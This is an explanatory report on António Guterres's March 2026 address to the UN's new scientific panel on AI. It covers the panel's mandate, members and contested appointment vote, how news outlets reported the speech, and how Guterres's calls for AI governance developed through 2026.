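# António Guterres's March 2026 address to the UN scientific panel on AI

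## The Panel's first meeting and the two published texts

On 3 March 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, opened the first meeting of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts who summarize AI research for all governments. Guterres told them that governments need a common scientific understanding of AI before they can agree on what to do about it. He said that the Panel had only a few months to supply a first version of that understanding, and that its independence would help people trust its advice. The UN published the full address that day in a press release, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Five days later the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, ran about two-thirds of it under Guterres's name as *AI panel races against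 time*, where it looks much like an opinion article.

Guterres, an engineer and former prime minister of Portugal, has led the UN since 1 January 2017. His successor takes office in January 2027, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, so he gave the address in his last full year in the post. The office is more visible than powerful. Under the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General is the organisation's "chief administrative officer" and performs other functions that the main UN bodies assign. He may also alert the Security Council to threats to international peace, according to the United Nations' *The Role of the Secretary-General*. He can make proposals, bring people together and speak in public, but he cannot write rules for states, on AI or anything else, or make them pay for the UN's work. When a reporter asked in February 2026 what made him confident that the United States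 would pay its dues, Guterres replied that "obligations are obligations", according to *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Member states agreed to create the Panel after a group of advisers convened by Guterres suggested it.

### From an advisory report to a resolution

That group was the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, made up of 39 experts from 33 countries. Guterres convened it for twelve months from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, three days before a UN summit on the future of international cooperation adopted its main text.

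The Advisory Body had compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The Advisory Body also worried about a gap in knowledge between the companies that own expensive AI laboratories and everyone else. Its first recommendation was an international scientific panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The panel's members would be unpaid volunteers. They would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, a quarterly digest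 on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks appeared.

Governments took up the idea almost at once. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, reproduces the relevant paragraphs in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. In these paragraphs, the member states decided to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments and other interested groups would discuss the subject. They left the details to later negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica.

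Those talks began in January 2025. The draft was first explicitly limited to non-military AI in its third revision, in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the text without a vote as Resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

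### What the Panel may and may not do

The Panel's main task under Resolution 79/325 is to write an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and to present it at the Global Dialogue. The task does not include running experiments or testing companies' models. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments what studies have found about AI and employment, for example, but not which labour law to pass. The Panel may also publish thematic briefs, and its co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year. It has no power to make or enforce rules, as the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states more than once.

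This is a narrower job than the Advisory Body had proposed. Instead of quarterly digests, the Panel writes briefs only if it sees a need. The resolution does not separately provide for the extra reports on new risks, though a thematic brief could cover the same risks. The Advisory Body had also wanted a new AI office inside the UN to support the experts. The Assembly instead asked Guterres to find staff "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

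The Panel's limit to non-military uses is slightly at odds with what Guterres has said. At the February press conference, a reporter for Al Jazeera Arabic asked about AI in war zones such as Gaza. Guterres called the weaponisation of AI a major concern and said he hoped the Panel would clarify what was happening. The resolution gives the Panel no mandate to do so, and it is unlikely to assess autonomous weapons. In the address, he told the members that AI would shape "peace and security". That is easier to reconcile with the resolution, since civilian AI can also affect security, for instance through disinformation.

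The resolution also leaves much about how the Panel should operate unspecified. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text. Oweke took part in UN negotiations on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides how experts draft reports, handle conflicts of interest and reach decisions. The AI Panel had to work this out for itself, which is why "establish your working methods" comes first in the list of tasks that Guterres gave the members in March.

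The Panel's future is also uncertain. The UN's FAQ describes it as a standing mechanism, unlike the temporary Advisory Body. But under the resolution, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, which it plans to do in 2027. The members' terms of office run past that date.

### Choosing the members

Guterres had to find the candidates through a public call, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for expertise in AI itself, in its applications, or in related fields such as law, ethics and economics. The posts are unpaid, UN employees could not apply, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or roughly 65 for each seat. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General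 upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies then reviewed the applications: ITU, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture).

On 4 February 2026 Guterres recommended 40 people to the Assembly, which alone could appoint them. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February, in a recorded vote that the United States had requested, for terms ending on 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

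The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the maximum, and every other country represented has one. According to the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, most are university researchers, and most of those work in computer science. Exceptions include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online at the London School of Economics; and Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician. A few members work for companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Russian bank Sberbank.

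The Panel's geographical balance is based on nationality, and some members work outside their home countries. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada. Others work in the countries they come from, such as Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda and Teresa Ludermir at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. Where members work matters somewhat because the Panel is supposed to bring in places that earlier AI initiatives left out. A researcher at an American university may know the conditions at home very well, but has access to computing power and colleagues that most researchers in their home country lack.

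### The meeting of 3 March

The members met online, and Guterres spoke from New York. A caption to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Attends First Meeting of Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* identifies the three officials beside him: Courtenay Rattray, his chief of staff; Guy Ryder, who heads policy work; and Amandeep Singh Gill, his Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In the address, Guterres thanked Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU, and Khaled El-Enany, the head of UNESCO, for taking part.

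Gill was there because he coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which handles its logistics and administration, and the two agency heads were there because ITU and UNESCO supply some of the secretariat's staff. According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's findings.

During the meeting the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and co-founder of the news site Rappler, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one, as the resolution requires. Guterres does not name either of them in the address. The co-chairs he does mention, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein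 Tammsaar of Estonia, are the two ambassadors who chaired the Global Dialogue.

Published accounts differ slightly on the date of the meeting, but it was almost certainly 3 March 2026. UN News' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* places it on "Tuesday", and 3 March was a Tuesday. The newspaper's closing note, the photo caption with Oweke's article and the UN's FAQ for the election of the co-chairs all give 3 March. The strongest evidence is the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026) from that day, in which Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, told reporters that Guterres had addressed the Panel "this morning" and that the members had chosen Ressa and Bengio.

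Some republished reports carry the date 4 March instead. One is MEXC's *Yoshua Bengio, Maria Ressa to co-chair UN’s AI panel* (2026), a story from Manila that the cryptocurrency exchange reposted on its website. The later date is almost certainly the date of the posting. Manila was thirteen hours ahead of New York that week, so it was already 4 March there when Dujarric spoke at midday.

The members first met in person in Madrid in April. Less than three months later, on 1 July, they released a preliminary report for the Global Dialogue in Geneva.

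### How the newspaper version differs from the address

The Daily Tribune article under Guterres's byline consists of excerpts from his remarks to the Panel's first meeting, according to a note at the end. Two weeks earlier, the paper had printed *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* (Guterres, 2026), also under his byline. That piece combined parts of a speech in New Delhi on 18 February with his statement on the Panel's appointment six days before, and it too ended with a note identifying its sources. Guterres appears to have published no separate opinion article about the Panel in March 2026, so citations of his "op-ed" on the subject probably refer to this speech.

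The full address runs to about 740 words and the newspaper version to about 480. Almost all the cuts are at the beginning and end. The newspaper left out the opening, in which Guterres congratulates the members, recalls meeting some of them in India and tells them that "the world is looking to you for clarity", a line UN News had used as its headline. It also left out a passage in which he describes the Panel as a chance to shape AI "while there is still time" and calls time the operative word. The newspaper took its headline from a later sentence, in which he says that the Panel, like AI itself, is in a race against time. In the full address, that sentence returns to a theme from the opening that the newspaper cut.

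The rest follows the UN's text closely, with small differences that don't change the argument. The paper inserted the Panel's full name in brackets after "you" to show whom Guterres was addressing, and dropped a remark that the Global Dialogue's co-chairs would be joining the meeting. It also includes the words "Dear Panel members" and gives López and Tammsaar the title of ambassador. Neither is in the press release, so the paper may have worked from a different UN transcript. The press release carries the UN's standard warning that it is not an official record.

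The cut at the end matters more. The newspaper version ends with Guterres's promise that the members are independent of every government, company and institution, "including the United Nations", and that this will help keep their advice impartial and trusted. In the full address, he then offers them the UN's support and explains that his own envoy will coordinate their secretariat and that two UN agencies will help to staff it. The newspaper version omits these arrangements, which make some people want to check whether the members are independent of the UN.

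## Guterres's case for shared facts before shared rules

Guterres's promise of independence comes at the end of a short argument in the address. He says that AI is changing very quickly and nobody can see everything it is doing. People who lack facts become afraid and stop trusting each other, he argues, so governments need a source of facts they all accept before they can agree on what to do. He made parts of this case in other speeches in 2026, though by the autumn he was asking governments for much more than a common understanding.

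### The steps of the argument

Guterres begins by recalling that hardly any other leaders mentioned AI at the General Assembly in 2017, and says it is now advancing "at lightning speed". He tells anyone who finds this too fast that the pace will never again be as slow as it is today. He is predicting further acceleration, but doesn't say whether it is good or whether anyone should try to restrain it, a question he took up six months later.

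Next he says that no country, company or field of research "can see the full picture alone", because AI is reshaping whole economies and societies. A hospital may know how well a diagnostic program works on its own patients, while a labour ministry knows which jobs are disappearing. That seems right, but some of these groups know much more than others. The company that trains a model knows things about it that no ministry can look up. The Panel can bring together published research, but it can't make companies reveal what they haven't published.

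Guterres bases the step about fear on his experience as a politician and diplomat, saying he has seen "how quickly fear can take hold when facts are missing or distorted", and how trust then breaks down. He gives no example. He also treats missing and distorted facts as one problem, though they need different remedies. A good report can supply missing facts, but if someone distorts facts on purpose, a report helps only when the audience trusts its authors more than the person distorting them. At his press conference on 4 February, Guterres said the Panel would help the world separate "fact from fakes, and science from slop", slop being slang for worthless AI-generated material. The Panel's forty unpaid experts publish one main report a year, so they are poorly placed to respond to individual falsehoods.

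Guterres tells the Panel's members that their work will help decision-makers "move from competing claims to shared facts", and from there to "workable solutions". These solutions are guardrails, innovation that serves the common good and closer international cooperation. The Panel supplies only the facts, and governments have to find the solutions, starting at the Global Dialogue. He cites the High-Level Advisory Body as an example of people with different views agreeing on concrete recommendations. This is fairly weak evidence, because the Advisory Body's members were experts speaking for themselves and did not have to defend a government's position as diplomats do.

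Guterres's final point, the promise that the Panel will be independent, follows from his case for shared facts. If the Panel seemed to work for one government or company, its findings would be just another competing claim.

### What the argument takes for granted

Guterres does not say in the address why governments disagree about AI. His argument is strong if they disagree mainly because they lack facts, but much weaker if they want different things.

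People at the UN have held similar views for some years. In 2023 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that "a common understanding of the risks" would be "a very important outcome", according to Quartz's *AI is on the world's mind*. But two governments can read the same report and draw opposite conclusions. If the report shows that a model is very good at breaking into computer networks, one government may want to restrict such models and another may want one for its intelligence service.

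At the General Assembly in September 2026, Donald Trump and Guterres did not seem to disagree about how powerful AI is. Trump preferred to call it "superintelligence" and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Moyo, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, 2026). He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control it (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A scientific report confirming that AI brings great power would hardly have changed Trump's mind, and it might even make a government keener to develop superintelligence first.

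In the March address, Guterres mentions only the lack of shared evidence, perhaps because he was talking to scientists, whose mandate does not let them recommend policy. Judging by his earlier speeches, he also thinks that the power of wealthy interests is a problem. In January, he complained to the General Assembly that the ultra-rich and the companies they control were "calling the shots like never before", and gave AI as his example, according to UN Thailand's *UN Secretary-General's General Assembly Remarks on Priorities for 2026*. On 19 February (the Daily Tribune's note gives 18 February), he opened a summit in New Delhi by warning against leaving AI "to the whims of a few billionaires". He also asked that audience to "replace hype and fear with shared evidence" (Guterres, 2026, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*).

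His premise is more convincing for technical standards than for the race to lead in AI. In a second New Delhi speech, on 20 February, he argued that "without a common baseline, fragmentation wins", with regions adopting incompatible policies and standards that raise costs and weaken safety, according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count* has a longer version, in which he says that countries that agree on how to test systems and measure risk can make their rules work together. If every regulator tests models in its own way, a company has to repeat the tests for each market, and regulators can make little use of results from abroad. Almost everyone would gain from a common method, and a scientific body could help governments find one, but it is harder to see how such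 a body could settle which country leads.

Guterres also treats fear as a product of ignorance, but some of the most worried people in 2026 were among the best informed. He himself said on 16 September that more and more of the people building AI were sounding the alarm, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). By November, leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) noted. All of them know a great deal about AI, yet they disagree, perhaps because a slowdown would affect their businesses differently or because they weigh the same evidence differently. In either case, a report would probably not settle the disagreement.

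In July, Guterres stated his premise for putting facts before rules: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* quotes the line and points out that governments had not waited to regulate AI. The European Union already had a law that sorts AI uses by risk, and China had restricted AI agents that resemble humans. A single country or bloc can therefore make rules before it fully understands AI. Guterres's claim holds up better for rules shared by 193 states, since none of them can impose its own reading of the evidence on all the others.

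### What he said and what reporters added

Guterres's address was less of a call for regulation than many accounts suggest. He says the Panel is "in a race against time", "geopolitical tensions are rising" and the world is a "fractured context" for its work. He doesn't say that laws or regulators are falling behind AI, and he doesn't name the United States or China as a rival in AI. He comes closest to calling governance slow when he says the Panel can help shape AI "while there is still time".

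Digital Watch's *UN warns of urgency in shaping responsible AI governance* describes Guterres as "arguing that governance efforts are struggling to keep pace" with technological change. But it then quotes his remark about never again moving so slowly, which is about acceleration and does not mention governance.

Another sentence from the address changed as news outlets repeated it. Guterres told the members that "the stakes for safe and responsible AI could not be greater". UN News kept the second half in quotation marks but wrote that "the need for shared understanding" and safe AI could not be greater. Three days after the meeting, the Manila Times editorial *The need for AI governance more urgent than ever* (2026) turned this into a need for "collective action". The editorial also calls for a framework of AI rules, which is the newspaper's own view, but a reader could easily take it for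 his. The words that UN News and the editorial attribute to him in quotation marks are accurate. Channel Africa's *Guterres tells new UN AI panel they carry “huge responsibility”* misquotes him as saying that the stakes "could not be higher", which was a UN News subheading. It also says he warned that misunderstandings about AI could feed geopolitical tension. In the address, he mentions such tension as the setting for the Panel's work but doesn't say that confusion about AI causes it.

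The least reliable version comes from the Nepali news site Ratopati. Its article, *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Guterres asked the Panel to establish global policies, safety standards and accountability frameworks. Resolution 79/325 requires the Panel's report to be non-prescriptive, so the Panel cannot do this. According to a note under the article, an AI system translated it and may have introduced errors.

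Guterres did hold the view that Digital Watch attributed to him, and he expressed it before and after the address. In December 2024 he warned the Security Council that AI was outpacing humanity's ability to govern it (UN Geneva, 2024). In New Delhi, less than two weeks before the Panel met, he said that AI was "outpacing our collective ability to fully understand it, let alone govern it" (UN News). He told the same audience, "We are barrelling into the unknown" (Arab News, *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI*, 2026).

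Guterres returned to the point in Geneva on 6 July. Reuters' *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies and others are deploying AI faster than "anyone" can keep up with, including its builders. The headline goes slightly further than that sentence, which doesn't mention rules. But it is fair to the speech as a whole, because he ended by hoping that people would remember the meeting as "the moment governance began to catch up with the technology" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

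Guterres also spoke of great-power rivalry without naming the rivals. On 4 February he spoke to reporters of "growing technological rivalry" and, in a video message, of "geopolitical fragmentation". In *Humanity Must Steer Technology, Not Other Way Around*, he presented digital cooperation as a remedy for it. In September a UN News story, reposted as Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), mentioned fears of an AI arms race between the United States and China. The story's writer named the two countries, while the words quoted from Guterres are "geopolitical divides".

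### "Only two other world leaders"

Guterres has repeatedly said that when he raised AI in his first General Assembly speech, in 2017, only two other leaders used the term. He said so in his General Assembly speech of September 2023, which *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* transcribes, in the March 2026 address, and again in Geneva. He certainly raised the subject himself, since Digital Watch's *United Nations General Assembly* lists a reference to AI in his speech of 19 September 2017. In Geneva he read out the passage, which calls AI "a game changer" that might also disrupt labour markets and global security.

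The number of other leaders is harder to confirm. The Associated Press reported in 2023, in a story carried by Quartz, that only three speakers brought up AI in the 2017 General Debate, the annual series of speeches by national leaders. If Guterres is one of the three, the figures match. But he speaks before the debate formally begins, so the Associated Press may have meant three national leaders, which would make his count one too low. The two figures also may not be independent, since the story appeared at about the time he was using the line in public, and the UN could have supplied the number.

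Such counts also depend on the method. For the 2023 debate, the Associated Press found more than 20 speakers who raised AI, while Digital Watch counted 39 speeches that featured it, though the Associated Press may have counted before the debate ended. The figure of two for 2017 is therefore plausible but could be slightly off. Either way, very few leaders mentioned AI that year.

### Whether the Panel is the first of its kind

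In the address, Guterres called the Panel "first-of-its-kind" and "something the world has never seen before". He was a little more careful in February and July, when he called it the first "global, fully independent scientific body" for closing the gap in knowledge about AI and assessing its effects on economies and societies. UN News (2026) shortened this to the first global scientific panel on AI.

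The obvious comparison for the Panel is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 100 experts review research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN, nominated the report's advisers, who comment on drafts but do not control the text. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and now also co-chairs the Panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, weeks before the Panel met. By then, scientists from many countries had been summarising AI research for governments for about two years.

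Every UN member state had a say in creating the Panel, including the many that had joined none of the earlier AI initiatives. The International AI Safety Report began with a group of invited governments, and the British government provides its secretariat. The Panel also has a wider scope, covering AI's opportunities and effects on society as well as its risks. If "global" means that all UN members took part in setting it up, the Panel is probably the first. Calling it "something the world has never seen before" is an exaggeration, especially since the UN's advisers modelled it on the IPCC.

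The International AI Safety Report had already given governments many shared facts, but most of them had no part in producing it. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Guterres said that the Panel would let all states, "regardless of their technological capacity", engage "on an equal footing", in a statement the Daily Tribune reprinted under his name. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to UN News. Equal participation is arguably a better reason for having the Panel than the one he gives in the address, because it holds even if governments disagree for reasons other than missing facts.

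### From "shared understanding" to "Do not wait"

When the Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, Guterres's new message to governments was "Do not wait." He argued that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and their people will have in the result. His remarks, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), end with "The science is here" and "We can no longer say we did not know." He then left the co-chairs to present the findings without him, out of respect for the Panel's independence.

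In March he had told the members that facts would lead to solutions. Four months later he thought there were enough facts to start, though in the same remarks he called the panel's report preliminary and a "downpayment". He argued that delay was itself harmful, saying in a statement on the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* that "the cost of waiting is rising". This is in some tension with his remark that the world cannot govern what it cannot understand, but the two are compatible if a partial understanding is enough for a first set of rules.

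In Geneva five days later, Guterres took three warnings from the Panel's report. The first was about speed: the internet needed 15 years to reach a billion people and AI needed two. He also warned that a handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent, and that lies made with AI can now persuade people as well as the truth does. He then set out four priorities of his own:

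- **Safety:** common standards and tests for the most advanced systems, and an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under the pledge, companies would have to show that any system a child can reach is safe, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help.
- **Red lines:** people, not machines, make the final decision in high-stakes matters such as justice, healthcare and policing.
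- **Capacity:** more money, skills and computing power for developing countries.
- **Transparency:** major AI companies publish their systems' carbon, water and land use, and run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

Guterres also called for a ban on "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, though he acknowledged that the Global Dialogue deals only with civilian AI.

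Some of this was less new than a comparison with the March address may suggest. In New Delhi he had already asked for human oversight of high-stakes decisions, clean power for data centres and protection for children from untested AI. The March address was unusually mild because he was speaking to scientists at the start of their work and had little reason to tell them what companies should do. By July he had mostly hardened his demands on companies, which now included specific duties, and his sense of a deadline. He said that "we may be the last generation" that can set the terms on which people live with machines.

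Guterres took the warnings from the Panel's report and made the recommendations himself, which is roughly how the system is supposed to work. He did not need the report for all of them, since he would have opposed killer robots regardless of its findings.

### Pacing, oversight and a deadline

His position moved further in September, as AI companies increasingly called for slower development. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) describes the setting of his 16 September press conference. He spent nearly half of his opening remarks on AI, according to Global Issues, and called "runaway" AI one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

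He still wanted a "shared understanding", but now for the more specific purpose of helping governments work out together when increasingly powerful systems "may require stronger safeguards", according to Xinhua. He did not ask for a pause. He said that voluntary pauses would fail if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify, and that if AI development should slow down when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions". In March he had told people worried about the pace of AI development only that it would get faster.

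On 22 September, Guterres gave his last speech to the General Assembly's annual debate. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) observed that major powers were increasingly bypassing the UN at the time. "The danger is technology without accountability", Guterres said. He called for AI to be developed at a responsible pace and for an international framework, with independent oversight, to manage its risks. According to Moyo, he also compared AI with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when rival states set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and keep crises from escalating.

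That comparison gives him a better argument than the one in the address. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons because both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, even though they remained enemies and no report had cleared up their differences. If a few governments similarly fear losing control of AI, they could exchange safety information and accept checks without agreeing on much else. Scientific evidence would still matter, since they would have to believe in the danger first. The Panel had published a thematic brief on AI safety and loss of human control shortly before the debate. One weakness of the comparison is that both superpowers had seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city, while the worst AI risks are still partly predictions.

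At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres urged member states to develop the risk framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted governments to be more open about serious AI incidents and near misses, so that they could learn from each other's mistakes. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

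The next day he told the Security Council that AI was changing economies, societies and security faster than institutions could adapt, a claim reporters had read into the March address. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also returned to shared facts, saying that parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace. He said the Panel now gives all countries the same evidence, and they must use it, along with the Global Dialogue, to "build effective cooperation". He added that companies must answer for what they build, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, and again called for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. His one-year deadline for the framework falls in November 2027, ten months into his successor's term.

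## Two other views of the UN's role in AI

By November 2026, Guterres wanted governments to agree within a year on an international framework for managing AI's risks. American officials had objected to such plans in February, when they voted against appointing the Panel's members. Most developing countries, along with China and Russia, welcome a UN role in AI, but they mainly want the UN to help them get and use the technology.

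### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly can fill expert posts without a vote, as it did earlier in the same meeting for two members of a UN oversight body. For the Panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote, which makes each country's choice public. According to the United Nations, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian member.

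The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed out that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. Support was overwhelming among the countries that voted, but 72 of the 193 member states did not vote at all, so the panel's members took up their posts with the recorded backing of about three-fifths of the UN. Countries miss votes for many reasons, so those 72 absences are weak evidence of what the countries think.

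The American representative expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted", citing sovereignty. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that, in her view, will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

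The Associated Press identifies the speaker as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, and quotes more of her reasons. She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that might be influenced by authoritarian governments, which want "controlled surveillance societies". It would work with "like-minded nations" instead. She also complained of the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

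The argument about core missions is probably the weakest of these. The UN Charter also lists cooperation on economic and social problems among the organisation's purposes, and the United States led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, under President Biden. The objection also came rather late, since no government insisted on a vote when the Assembly created the Panel in August 2025.

Paraguay appears never to have explained its vote. The UN's account of the meeting includes no statement from Paraguay's representative, who also did not speak when the Assembly questioned the Panel's co-chairs in June. Paraguay voted against a list that Uruguay had just endorsed on behalf of the Group of 77, the bloc of about 134 developing countries to which both belong. Paraguay may have wanted to support the United States, but that is a guess.

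### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the American case at greater length to the Security Council on 24 September 2025, a month after the Assembly created the Panel. He said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He argued that broad regulation concentrates power, slows innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also dismissed worries about social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

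Shortly after the February vote, Kratsios repeated the rejection at the AI summit in New Delhi, where Guterres also spoke. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) singled out the Global Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world left unused for decades when it could have supplied abundant energy. The comparison is a fair reminder that too much caution has drawbacks. But France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power while belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so international oversight probably wasn't what held the technology back.

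Kratsios supports some AI rules. In the same speech he said that people will not trust AI without policies that safeguard their interests, and that the administration wanted to help Congress write a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He said AI governance should serve "particular people" and therefore "must be local", and he prefers that each country make its own rules, with separate ones for each industry and use.

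A June 2026 US executive order invites AI developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Since the administration won't require licences of its own companies, it was unlikely to accept a UN licensing requirement.

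There is a serious argument about accountability. Americans can vote out a government that regulates AI badly, but they have no such power over an assembly where 193 governments each have one vote and many never face a free election. Kratsios also argues that safety-focused policy protects the leading companies, which seems plausible because a large company can afford lawyers and testing that a small one can't.

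The third strand concerns China. *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's July 2025 strategy, says that many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by two researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes these passages and explains that the administration sees global governance as an obstacle in its race with China.

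This was a change from Donald Trump's first term, when the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that support responsible uses of the technology. Under Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States changed course in 2025, when it declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit and then, at the Security Council, rejected global governance of AI outright.

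Supporters of the UN's role reply that AI doesn't stay inside the country that regulates it. At the February meeting, Spain's representative said that AI requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Morocco's representative told the Assembly in June that more than 80 countries were writing their own rules, and that "national rules stop at borders". If a company trains a model in one country and criminals use it to attack hospitals in another, the second country's laws can do little about how the company tested the model. Kratsios leaves room for "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", so he would presumably propose agreements between governments that have chosen each other as partners. Such agreements could work for many problems, but they would help less with any that involve China.

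### Whether the objection fits the Panel

Taken literally, the American objection does not apply to the Panel, which has no power to regulate. In September 2025, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into the regulation of AI, and said that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

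The Panel's co-chairs have mostly kept to this position. On 19 June 2026 they briefed the General Assembly on the forthcoming preliminary report, and several delegations asked whether it would contain recommendations. Yoshua Bengio said it would not, because a panel that made them would be "very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the evidence. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) includes an automatic transcript.

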